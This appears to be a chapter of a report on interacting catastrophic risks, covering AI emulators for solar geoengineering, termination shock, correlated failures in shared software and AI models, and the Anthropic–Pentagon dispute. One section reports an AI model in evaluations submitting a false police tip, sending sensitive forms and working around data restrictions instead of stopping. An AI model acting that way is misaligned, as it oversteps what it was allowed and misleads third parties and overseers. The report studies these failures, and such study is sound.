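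Governments have agreed on very little about solar radiation modification (SRM). The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026). The climate treaties contain essentially nothing about SRM, as Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk note in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025). The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports legal researchers' view that international law weighs against using it.

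There is little direct evidence on AI in SRM decisions. Scientists use AI to imitate climate models, but no SRM programme is running, so AI has never managed one. Most claims about this pathway are therefore inferred from simulations, other complex systems and how governments have behaved in past crises.

### Whether to start and how much to cool

Conventional climate models solve physical equations and run so slowly that even a supercomputer can test only a limited number of plans. An emulator is an AI model that learns from their output to produce similar results much faster. Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, trained one on more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 experiments with stratospheric particles. Earlier emulators simulate the weather step by step, and a leading one took nearly three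 hours to cover ten years. The new emulator can directly simulate a chosen decade, year or month.

This speed lets researchers run the same plan many times and see how widely the outcomes vary. But repeated runs can't resolve the differences between the climate models an emulator was trained on, because the emulator reproduces them. SRM could start to lower the global average temperature within months, but Lazard explains that the cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. For some regions, some models project that SRM would bring more rain, while others project less.

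Emulators inform a government's decision to start cooling the climate, but the government would also have to weigh its own heat and drought against the effects on its neighbours. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 for rehearsing such choices. AI systems might one day advise on them too.

Researchers have gone further in automating the choice of where and how much to cool. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the oceans of a simulated Earth by 4 °C. An optimisation program then chose how strongly to cool the sea surface in five latitude bands, updating the settings every eight days, to bring land temperatures back to normal. Over two simulated years, the cooling removed about 92% of the warming over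 land. The same plan also worked in an AI emulator and in a model that combines physics with machine learning.

The side effects depended on the goal the researchers set. When the goal was to restore the average land temperature, the program concentrated its cooling at the equator and left the region too dry. When the goal was to restore the pattern of temperatures across the land, it used about 10% more cooling and also brought rainfall close to normal, although rainfall was not part of the goal. Both plans would look successful on a chart of average temperature. The choice of goal can therefore determine whether people near the equator get enough rain, but officials might leave it to engineers because it looks like a technical setting.

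This study tested a method, not a usable plan. The researchers cooled the model's sea directly instead of simulating particles, and they measured success against the model's climate without warming. A real operator would have neither that control over the sea nor such an exact target.

### Adjusting the cooling

Operators would have to adjust a cooling programme as conditions changed. Tang and Kemp explain in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2024) that after a large volcanic eruption, operators might need to scale the programme down within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the opposite hemisphere to keep temperatures even.

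*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests using established control theory to adjust the amount of particles based on satellite measurements. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposes studying a more ambitious approach, in which software would learn by trial and error on a fast emulator. Tang and Kemp briefly discuss this idea and worry that nobody could see why such a system made its choices, and that it might learn incorrectly from incomplete data.

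The case for letting a machine adjust the cooling is weaker than in missile defence, because the atmosphere responds slowly. Waxman and colleagues want operators to be able to change the pattern of cooling significantly within a month, which is long enough for people to review a recommendation. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, holding each band at its average setting worked as well, within the margin of error, as letting the program change the settings every eight days. The benefit came from finding a good pattern, which people could examine before using it. A real programme would need some changes as emissions rose, but probably not every week.

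### Who gets the blame for a bad season

If drought ruins a country's harvest in the third year of a cooling programme, its government will want to know whether SRM caused the drought. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that natural swings in a region's climate can exceed the effect of SRM for years or decades, so a programme could appear to be failing even when it is working as designed. AI may be good at finding faint signals in noisy data, but until somebody deploys SRM, developers can practise only on simulations and data from volcanic eruptions. Kushnir argues that the tools for measuring SRM still need to be built and that engineered particles, which are Stardust's own business, could help.

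Weather records alone would rarely show whether SRM had caused a drought. If severe droughts used to strike one year in ten and SRM doubled that rate, detecting the change with the usual statistical confidence would take most of a century of records. If SRM raised the rate only to one year in eight, it would take about a thousand years. Governments would not wait that long, so they would turn to models. One country's model might point to SRM as the cause of the drought while another's pointed to chance. Both results could be scientifically defensible, since climate models already disagree about regional rainfall.

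Cheap emulators could make such disputes worse if each government trusted only its own. They could also help, because each side could run the other's model on the same data and see where the results differ. Wiener and colleagues propose regular international assessments and a transparent monitoring system, which would give rival governments at least some shared evidence. Tang and Kemp expect quarrels over blame and compensation to add to international tension, but they think nobody can predict whether those quarrels would lead to armed conflict.

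### When to stop

Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that operators could end SRM safely by reducing it slowly, contrary to the common claim that it can never stop once it has started. To keep warming to 0.2 °C per decade, roughly the fastest rate expected in a world that cuts emissions sharply, operators would need 50 years for each degree of cooling they phase out.

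Waxman and colleagues, by contrast, would require a system to support a gradual phase-down over "years to a decade". Removing one degree of cooling in ten years would be five times as fast as Parker and Irvine's schedule. The slow warming of the oceans would delay some of the effect, but warming in the first decade would probably still be around twice Parker and Irvine's limit. Ten years is therefore long enough only for a small programme. An emulator could compare possible schedules, but any schedule for a large programme would have to last through many changes of government.

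### How AI could mislead or fail

An AI climate model may be trained on a climate that no longer exists. SRM would combine high carbon dioxide with dimmed sunlight for decades, and nobody has ever measured such a climate. Volcanic eruptions are the nearest natural example, but their cooling fades within a few years. Only 39 of the 315 experiments in the collection assembled by Irvin and colleagues include stratospheric particles. *AI for Safe Climate Cooling* (Roesch, Bommer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting an existing AI climate model to SRM. It also proposes using explainable AI, methods that show what a model's predictions depend on, so that experts can catch physical relationships the model has learned wrongly. This would help with errors that experts can recognise, but SRM could also produce effects they don't expect.

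Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if both can make the same mistake, as two missile sensors can when they depend on one program. In the study by Dubey and colleagues, the model that produced the plan and one of the two that confirmed it share the part that computes the movement of the air.

False confidence might encourage one state to act alone. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, which several countries could afford. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate, so the greater concern is a powerful state. An official in such a state might hear that a plan removes "92% of warming" and mistake this for a real-world forecast, when it describes land temperatures in a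 simplified simulation. But a good forecast could restrain a government by showing that its neighbours would lose their rain and might retaliate. Only experiments with officials could show which effect is stronger.

The control system could also fail while cooling was under way. A complete halt would be obvious and would leave time for repairs. A slow error, such as releasing slightly too much in one hemisphere every month, could be more dangerous because natural variation would hide it. Waxman and colleagues set detailed limits for the particles, the ozone layer and the accuracy of monitoring, and would require a system to predict its effect on sunlight to within 10%, but they list no requirements for software, AI or cybersecurity. This is a serious omission. Parker and Irvine think it would be hard to stop hundreds of aircraft at many airfields with a physical attack, but they accept that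 a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once.

### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) makes the best-known argument that SRM could turn one disaster into two. In its scenario, climate change becomes severe enough for governments to begin SRM. Temperatures stay stable but emissions continue, so the warming that SRM masks grows every year. Everybody knows that stopping would be dangerous, which gives governments a strong reason to continue. Then a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other catastrophe destroys society's ability to continue. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, and temperatures rise rapidly for people already weakened by the catastrophe.

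In the pandemic version of Baum and colleagues' scenario, a large part of the world's population dies and trade between regions ends. The survivors live in isolated farming regions and return to manual labour as their fuel and fertiliser run out. People farmed that way for thousands of years, so the survivors could probably manage in a stable climate. But with temperatures rising by several degrees per decade, a few hot days at the wrong moment could ruin a harvest, and farmers might not know from one year to the next which crops would grow. Even if they knew, they might not have the seeds. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, though they also describe an outcome in which survivors adapt and build a stronger civilisation. They say there is "virtually zero understanding" of how a society would cope with such warming after a collapse.

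If a single country ran the cooling programme and only that country collapsed, others could restart the cooling or at least phase it out slowly. A broad international programme would be harder to stop, but a disaster large enough to stop it would leave nobody to take over. Such a programme might also have run for longer and so be offsetting more warming.

Baum and colleagues conclude that a decision about SRM should depend on which choice makes the permanent loss of advanced civilisation less likely. In a simplified version of their reasoning, let *c* be the chance that climate change without SRM causes such a loss, *d* the chance that a disaster stops SRM, and *x* the added chance that the resulting rapid warming makes the disaster permanent. If SRM otherwise removed the climate danger completely, it would reduce the total risk only when *d* × *x* is smaller than *c*. With *d* at 10% and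 *x* at 5%, SRM would be worthwhile only if *c* were above 0.5%. Nobody knows the true values, but if AI makes a war, a pandemic or an infrastructure failure more likely during the programme, *d* rises and the case for SRM weakens, even if AI plays no part in the cooling.

The double catastrophe meets the test for interaction between risks because the rapid warming would not happen without SRM, and SRM would probably not stop without the first disaster.

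### How fast the warming would be

Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2 °C per decade after SRM stops, but the simulated programme had hidden a great deal of warming. Parker and Irvine use a rule drawn from a range of climate models: about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. By this rule, a programme would have to hide about 4 °C of warming for temperatures to rise by 2 °C in the first decade after it stops. The table shows the rates the rule gives for smaller programmes, alongside ordinary rates of warming.

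| Situation | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| Observed between 1997–2006 and 2007–2016 | about 0.1 °C |
| Fastest rate expected with sharp emission cuts | about 0.2 °C |
| Fastest rate expected with very high emissions | about 0.5 °C |
| Sudden end of SRM hiding 0.4 °C | about 0.2 °C extra in the first decade |
| Sudden end of SRM hiding 1 °C | about 0.5 °C extra in the first decade |
| Sudden end of SRM hiding 4 °C | about 2 °C extra in the first decade |

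*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* warns that the rapid warming of a termination shock might set off other large changes, such as a collapse of the Atlantic current system or a release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

### Whether backup capacity could prevent it

Parker and Irvine reply that most writers had described how bad a termination shock would be without asking how likely it was. For a shock to happen, SRM would have to be masking a substantial amount of warming, stop suddenly, and stay off for many months. Without new releases, 98% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a week and 92% after a month. It would take more than eight months for half of them to disappear. If anybody restarted the programme within a few months, temperatures would hardly have changed. *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer on the SRM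 website SRM360, puts the time limit for restarting at a year or two.

Parker and Irvine think that spare aircraft in several countries would protect a programme against almost any local disaster. Money would rarely be the obstacle. If the world's 20 largest economies shared the cost, global output would have to fall by more than 90% before SRM took up 1% of their remaining output. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still pay for SRM alone with 1% of what remained. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. If several countries could keep SRM going, no single government could force it to end, although Parker and Irvine concede that this would trap poor countries suffering from its side effects.

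They make an exception for a global calamity, such as a full nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic, and say that few policies could keep SRM going through one. They add that losing SRM would make such a calamity worse, but so would a collapse of farming or health care. That is true, but people already depend on farming and health care, whereas they could still choose not to depend on SRM.

Tang and Kemp mainly object that governments often fail to do what they can easily afford. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost at most $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production remained far too low. This is a fair criticism of relying on governments to act sensibly after a disaster. It is a weaker objection to relying on spare aircraft that governments have already bought and staffed, though Tang and Kemp doubt that countries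 would consistently pay for these either.

### If the first disaster is an AI failure, a war or a pandemic

An AI failure confined to the control system would be the easiest of the three to survive. The aircraft, factories and crews would be intact, and staff would have months to go back to manual operation, provided they still knew how. The danger would be greater if every country's backup fleet depended on the same software, because one fault could ground them all, and greater still if the failure also cut power and communications for a long time. None of the work discussed here models that last case, but Tang and Kemp examine a similar one, a solar storm severe enough to damage electronics worldwide. They expect power failures lasting months or years and consider a termination shock highly likely if SRM were offsetting enough warming.

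If a nuclear war interrupted SRM, soot from burning cities would quickly add to the cooling from SRM. Both cooling effects would then fade, and temperatures would rise steeply. The war might also destroy backup aircraft or the electronics they need, and former enemies would have to cooperate to restart the programme. Baum and colleagues, like Tang and Kemp, say that no one has yet modelled this combination in detail.

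A pandemic would leave the machinery undamaged but might kill or disperse the people who run it. Surviving governments would probably put hospitals and food first. They could restart the cooling in time if the disease passed quickly, but perhaps not if it returned in waves for several years. Parker and Irvine's spare aircraft would need spare crews who could work in isolation. Keeping these crews would cost less than rebuilding a fleet and would also help with an AI failure.

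### How Tang and Kemp judge the risk

Tang and Kemp find no known mechanism by which SRM's direct effects on ecosystems would cause a global catastrophe, but they can't rule one out. They see the main danger as "latent risk", their term for risk that stays dormant until another disaster activates it. SRM would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but the unlikely ones much worse. They rate the evidence as limited for nearly every danger they list, and they leave open whether SRM would be worse overall than climate change without it.

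The latent risk accumulates over time. Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war during a 50-year phase-out would be about 36%. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a much lower annual chance would matter over 50 years.

Their preferred safeguard is to use less SRM and combine it with other approaches. This fits Parker and Irvine's finding that suddenly ending a few tenths of a degree of cooling would not cause a termination shock. Limiting cooling to that amount would prevent a shock whether an AI failure, a war or a pandemic stopped the SRM, without depending on backups that might fail. But the limit would be hard to keep, since Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to SRM when warming is extreme and cooperation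 has broken down, which is when a few tenths of a degree would seem least adequate.

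## Failures in shared software, networks and AI models

One fault or attack can weaken several defences against catastrophe at once if they share technology. Warning centres, hospitals, power grids and emergency phone lines have different staff and do different jobs, but they increasingly run on the same software, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and consult the same AI models. Spare aircraft for a cooling programme would likewise be of little use if the fault that grounded the main fleet grounded them too.

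### How one event defeats several safeguards

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency generators in 2011, but nearly all of them were exposed to the same tsunami, which left only one supplying power. That generator was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked, and it helped save two of the plant's six reactors.

Even a small shared weakness can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail on 1 occasion in 100. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million occasions. If 5% of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 2,000 occasions, which is 500 times as often. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely changes that figure. Removing the shared cause or adding a safeguard that works differently, like the air-cooled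 generator, helps far more.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure leads to the next. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators did not notice that power lines were failing. Each lost line overloaded others, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to stop the cascade. The blackout then became a common cause of other failures, because hospitals, phone networks and water plants all depended on the same grid.

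An outage is harmful by itself, but it creates a joint scenario only when it disables a defence against another hazard. For example, a hospital network failure usually delays operations, but in the first week of an epidemic it may also hide the outbreak.

### Attacks and outages that cross sectors

The most damaging case so far is NotPetya, malicious software that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The attack forced staff at Chernobyl to check radiation levels by hand. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its network and rebuilt it with the help of a copy in Ghana, which had survived only because a power cut disconnected it. The drug maker Merck had to halt some production, which was partly why it borrowed vaccine doses from an American government stockpile.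 The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

The NotPetya malware disrupted both a radiation monitor and a vaccine factory because they ran similar software. Few risk assessments would have considered the two together. The harm was mostly financial because there was no radiation leak or pandemic at the time.

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks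 remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. Because PHP mainly runs websites, widespread attacks would probably have done more damage to public information and online services than to power stations.

A string of outages followed within weeks. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven organisations that had trouble between 11 and 17 November:

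- Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
- A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- United Airlines had a system outage of its own three days later.
- A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
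- An internal update interrupted several Apple services.
- Customers had trouble signing in to Marriott's website and app.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or malicious, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The NSA said its network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert. Both accounts could be true if staff installed the patches during scheduled maintenance. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system around this time, but nobody has connected the breach to the outages.

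Chance could explain seven outages in a week. If outages big enough to make the news happened independently, at an average of two a week, about one year in five would include a week with seven or more. Reporters also look harder for outages once they have reported on some. So the November cluster is weak evidence of a common cause. The NSA's outage is the most relevant of the seven because, if Clayton is right, an alert about public websites led indirectly to the failure of a classified network.

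### Dependence on a few suppliers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines but were concentrated in large organisations that take security seriously. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

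Organisations still have good reasons to choose a big supplier. Suppose each of 100 hospitals runs its own system, which fails on 1 day in 100. On an average day one hospital is down, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 switch to a supplier whose system fails on only 1 day in 1,000, each hospital has a tenth as much downtime. But about once every three years, all 100 fail on the same day and none can take another's patients. Switching is sensible for each hospital, but when they all switch, they create a risk that none of them had before.

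Cloud computing is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together taking roughly 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can usually keep working if one fails. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported that two of the three zones in its Emirati region were badly impaired. Separate zones protect well against local accidents such as a fire or a burst pipe, but less well against a war, which can threaten every data centre in a region.

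The known disruption was to banks, apps and other businesses in the Gulf, and customers with copies of their data on other continents could switch to those copies. But the strikes mean that backups now also have to withstand military attack. A commercial data centre may serve both an army and a hospital, which gives an enemy a military reason to attack computers the hospital depends on. If the hospital's staff also rely on an AI model that runs there, they may lose access to the model and their records at the same time.

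The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which records a meeting of about 50 specialists in July 2025, explains why companies don't fix security weaknesses in shared systems on their own. A company that invests in security pays the full cost, but the benefits are shared by everyone a failure would have harmed. It is also often unclear who would be liable if an AI system caused harm. The report suggests using liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward companies that invest more.

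### When different AI models make the same mistake

Buying AI models from several companies helps protect against outages at any one supplier, since one company's servers can fail while another's keep running. It helps much less with errors, because models from different companies often get the same things wrong.

Researchers have measured this in several ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems.

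| Study | What it counted | Observed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 60% | 33% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | The same, on harder questions with more options | 42% | 13% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kohli, 9 models | All nine are wrong | 5.1% | under 0.1% if errors were unrelated |
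| Chen, 67 models | All 67 are wrong | 5.2% | 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models fail together |

Comparing the multiple-choice results with random guessing overstates how unusual the shared errors are, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to mislead people too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer could have chosen that pair for independence without knowing how similar their errors were.

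Kohli converts such overlaps into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could raise this only to about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

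That test treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most people did not. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were also worth only two independent votes on a test with definite answers. People share errors too, but Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

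Testing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. In Chen's result, all 67 models failed together more than twice as often as pairwise tests would have predicted. The result rests on just 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. It also depends on the form of the question. When models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of picking from a list, all of them failed on 12.7%. With a list, one of 67 models will often be right by luck, but officials in a crisis rarely have a list that is sure to include the right answer.

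Shared errors can also block a good warning. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Much of that gap may be legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should expect 20 rejections. But if a doctor reported a strange illness to 20 health agencies, every agency's software might filter out the report for the same bad reason.

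### Using one model to check another

Companies already use AI models to check the work of other models. The arrangement fails when both accept the same false claim, because nothing then alerts anybody. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the rate of such false agreement depends only on each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors:

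false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers that to 2.8%, while halving one model's error rate instead lowers it to 2.5%. Making the checker more accurate can therefore prevent more shared errors than making its errors less correlated with the other model's.

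Pairing AI models from different families did little to stop them accepting the same false claims in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 models that anybody can download on five sets of claims, and used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. In the worst case they found in the models' written answers, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

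A partial check for shared errors works without knowing the right answers. Two models are each given a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is mostly the kind of mistake a well-trained model makes. A detector trained to spot shared errors scored 0.82 on familiar subjects, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but at most 0.66 on new subjects, which a crisis is likely to involve.

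None of this research tested models on the work of a hospital, a power grid or a missile warning centre. How often models would fail together in those settings is unknown, and they could do so less often if engineers trained each one for a narrow task on separate data. But the results are a good reason to test two AI models together before counting the second as an independent safeguard. A laboratory test, a separate instrument or a phone call to someone at the site is less likely than a second model to fail for the same reasons as the first.

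### A false tip to the police

An AI error can also enter the work of an institution that never chose to use AI. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

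Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some of which involved federal, state and local government websites. The cases include submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. In most of them, the model could not finish a task as instructed and worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

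The spam filter worked, and a single false tip among many would probably have wasted only a few hours of a detective's time. For combined risks, it matters more that the error sat in another organisation's records for nearly 12 weeks without the police knowing. If thousands of copies of one model made the same mistake during an outbreak, several health agencies could receive false reports from apparently unconnected sources, and each might take the others' reports as confirmation. Nothing like this is known to have happened. An agency could reduce the danger by checking whether a sudden rise in reports matches physical evidence, such as hospital admissions.

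### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI also strengthens defences. Researchers used it to find the PHP flaws before any known mass attack, and in November the security company Calif used it to help find a flaw in Java, another language that many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix.

The specialists at the 2025 meeting expected defenders to gain from this. They thought criminals were using AI mainly to improve familiar methods that already paid well, and some expected defenders to fix flaws faster than attackers could find new ones. In that case, attackers would turn to deceiving people, for example with faked voices. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote, is less hopeful. He says AI is better at exploiting flaws than repairing them.

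The events of autumn 2026 suggest that installing a repair may be harder than writing it. PHP's developers had fixes ready on 21 October, but organisations had to install them quickly on systems that often can't be switched off for long. If every hospital installs a fix on the day it appears, a faulty fix can bring them all down together, as CrowdStrike's did, but if they all wait a week to see whether it works, attackers have a week to strike. A hospital can compromise by updating half of its machines first, so that a bad fix or a quick attacker is less likely to disable all of them. Organisations will face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

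The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three at once. If each rose by half, the risk would more than triple. Defensive AI that halved vulnerability would cancel much of that rise. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which effect is larger.

### Why the damage has stayed limited

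No failure of shared software has yet led to a global catastrophe. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours. Many dangerous systems are also partly isolated from public networks, and much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run widely used software.

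Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew no direct line from cybersecurity to any catastrophe, and this record fits their view better than it fits Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. But the defences that worked in Ukraine could weaken, because a utility that replaces its manual switches, or no longer employs people who know how to use them, loses its way of recovering. Isolating a network does not prevent every failure either, since the NSA's classified network failed without any sign of an attack.

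So far these failures have also mostly happened when nothing worse was going on. Suppose a country has one serious three-day outage a year and then faces a 30-day crisis, such as a fast-growing epidemic. If the timing is unrelated, the chance that an outage overlaps with the crisis is only about 9%. Overlap is more likely in a war, because an enemy can attack networks and data centres when a country most needs them, and staff rushing to patch their systems can accidentally cause further outages.

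## How war, pandemics and climate shocks raise the risk from AI

A war can disable the data centres that AI runs on. Wars, pandemics and repeated harvest failures can also affect how carefully people build, test and supervise AI. Governments in an emergency may deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly. Rivalry may stop companies and states from agreeing to slow down. A disaster may also take away the staff, money and attention that oversight needs.

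### Untested AI in an emergency

In spring 2020, dozens of American hospitals used a program from the medical software company Epic to predict which COVID-19 patients would get worse, before anyone had validated it on people with the disease. A later study at the University of Michigan found it moderately accurate. Other tools developed in the same rush were worse. Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers from 2020 on machine-learning systems that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest scans, and judged none of them fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their comparison scans from small children, so their software could score well just by distinguishing children from adults.

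Hospitals had a good reason to hurry, because waiting for a proper trial could also lead to deaths. Doctors still made the decisions, and a bad prediction affected one patient at a time. The same haste would be more dangerous with AI that acts by itself or makes mistakes nobody can reverse.

The argument that climate change raises the risk from AI is more speculative. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that severe climate change might make people desperate enough to try risky technologies, including AI, and that conflict over water and other resources could encourage reckless development. Both effects are plausible, but McAleese gives no example of either.

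### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

War puts pressure on the limits developers place on AI. The best-documented dispute over such limits is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

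On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

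Anthropic based its case largely on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its users intended, and that existing laws were written without AI's capabilities in mind. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

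The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Its officials also doubted that Claude would keep working when needed, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

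The courts reached different results because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling relies on a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can meet this definition without a bad motive. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes what each new version will do through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

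Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

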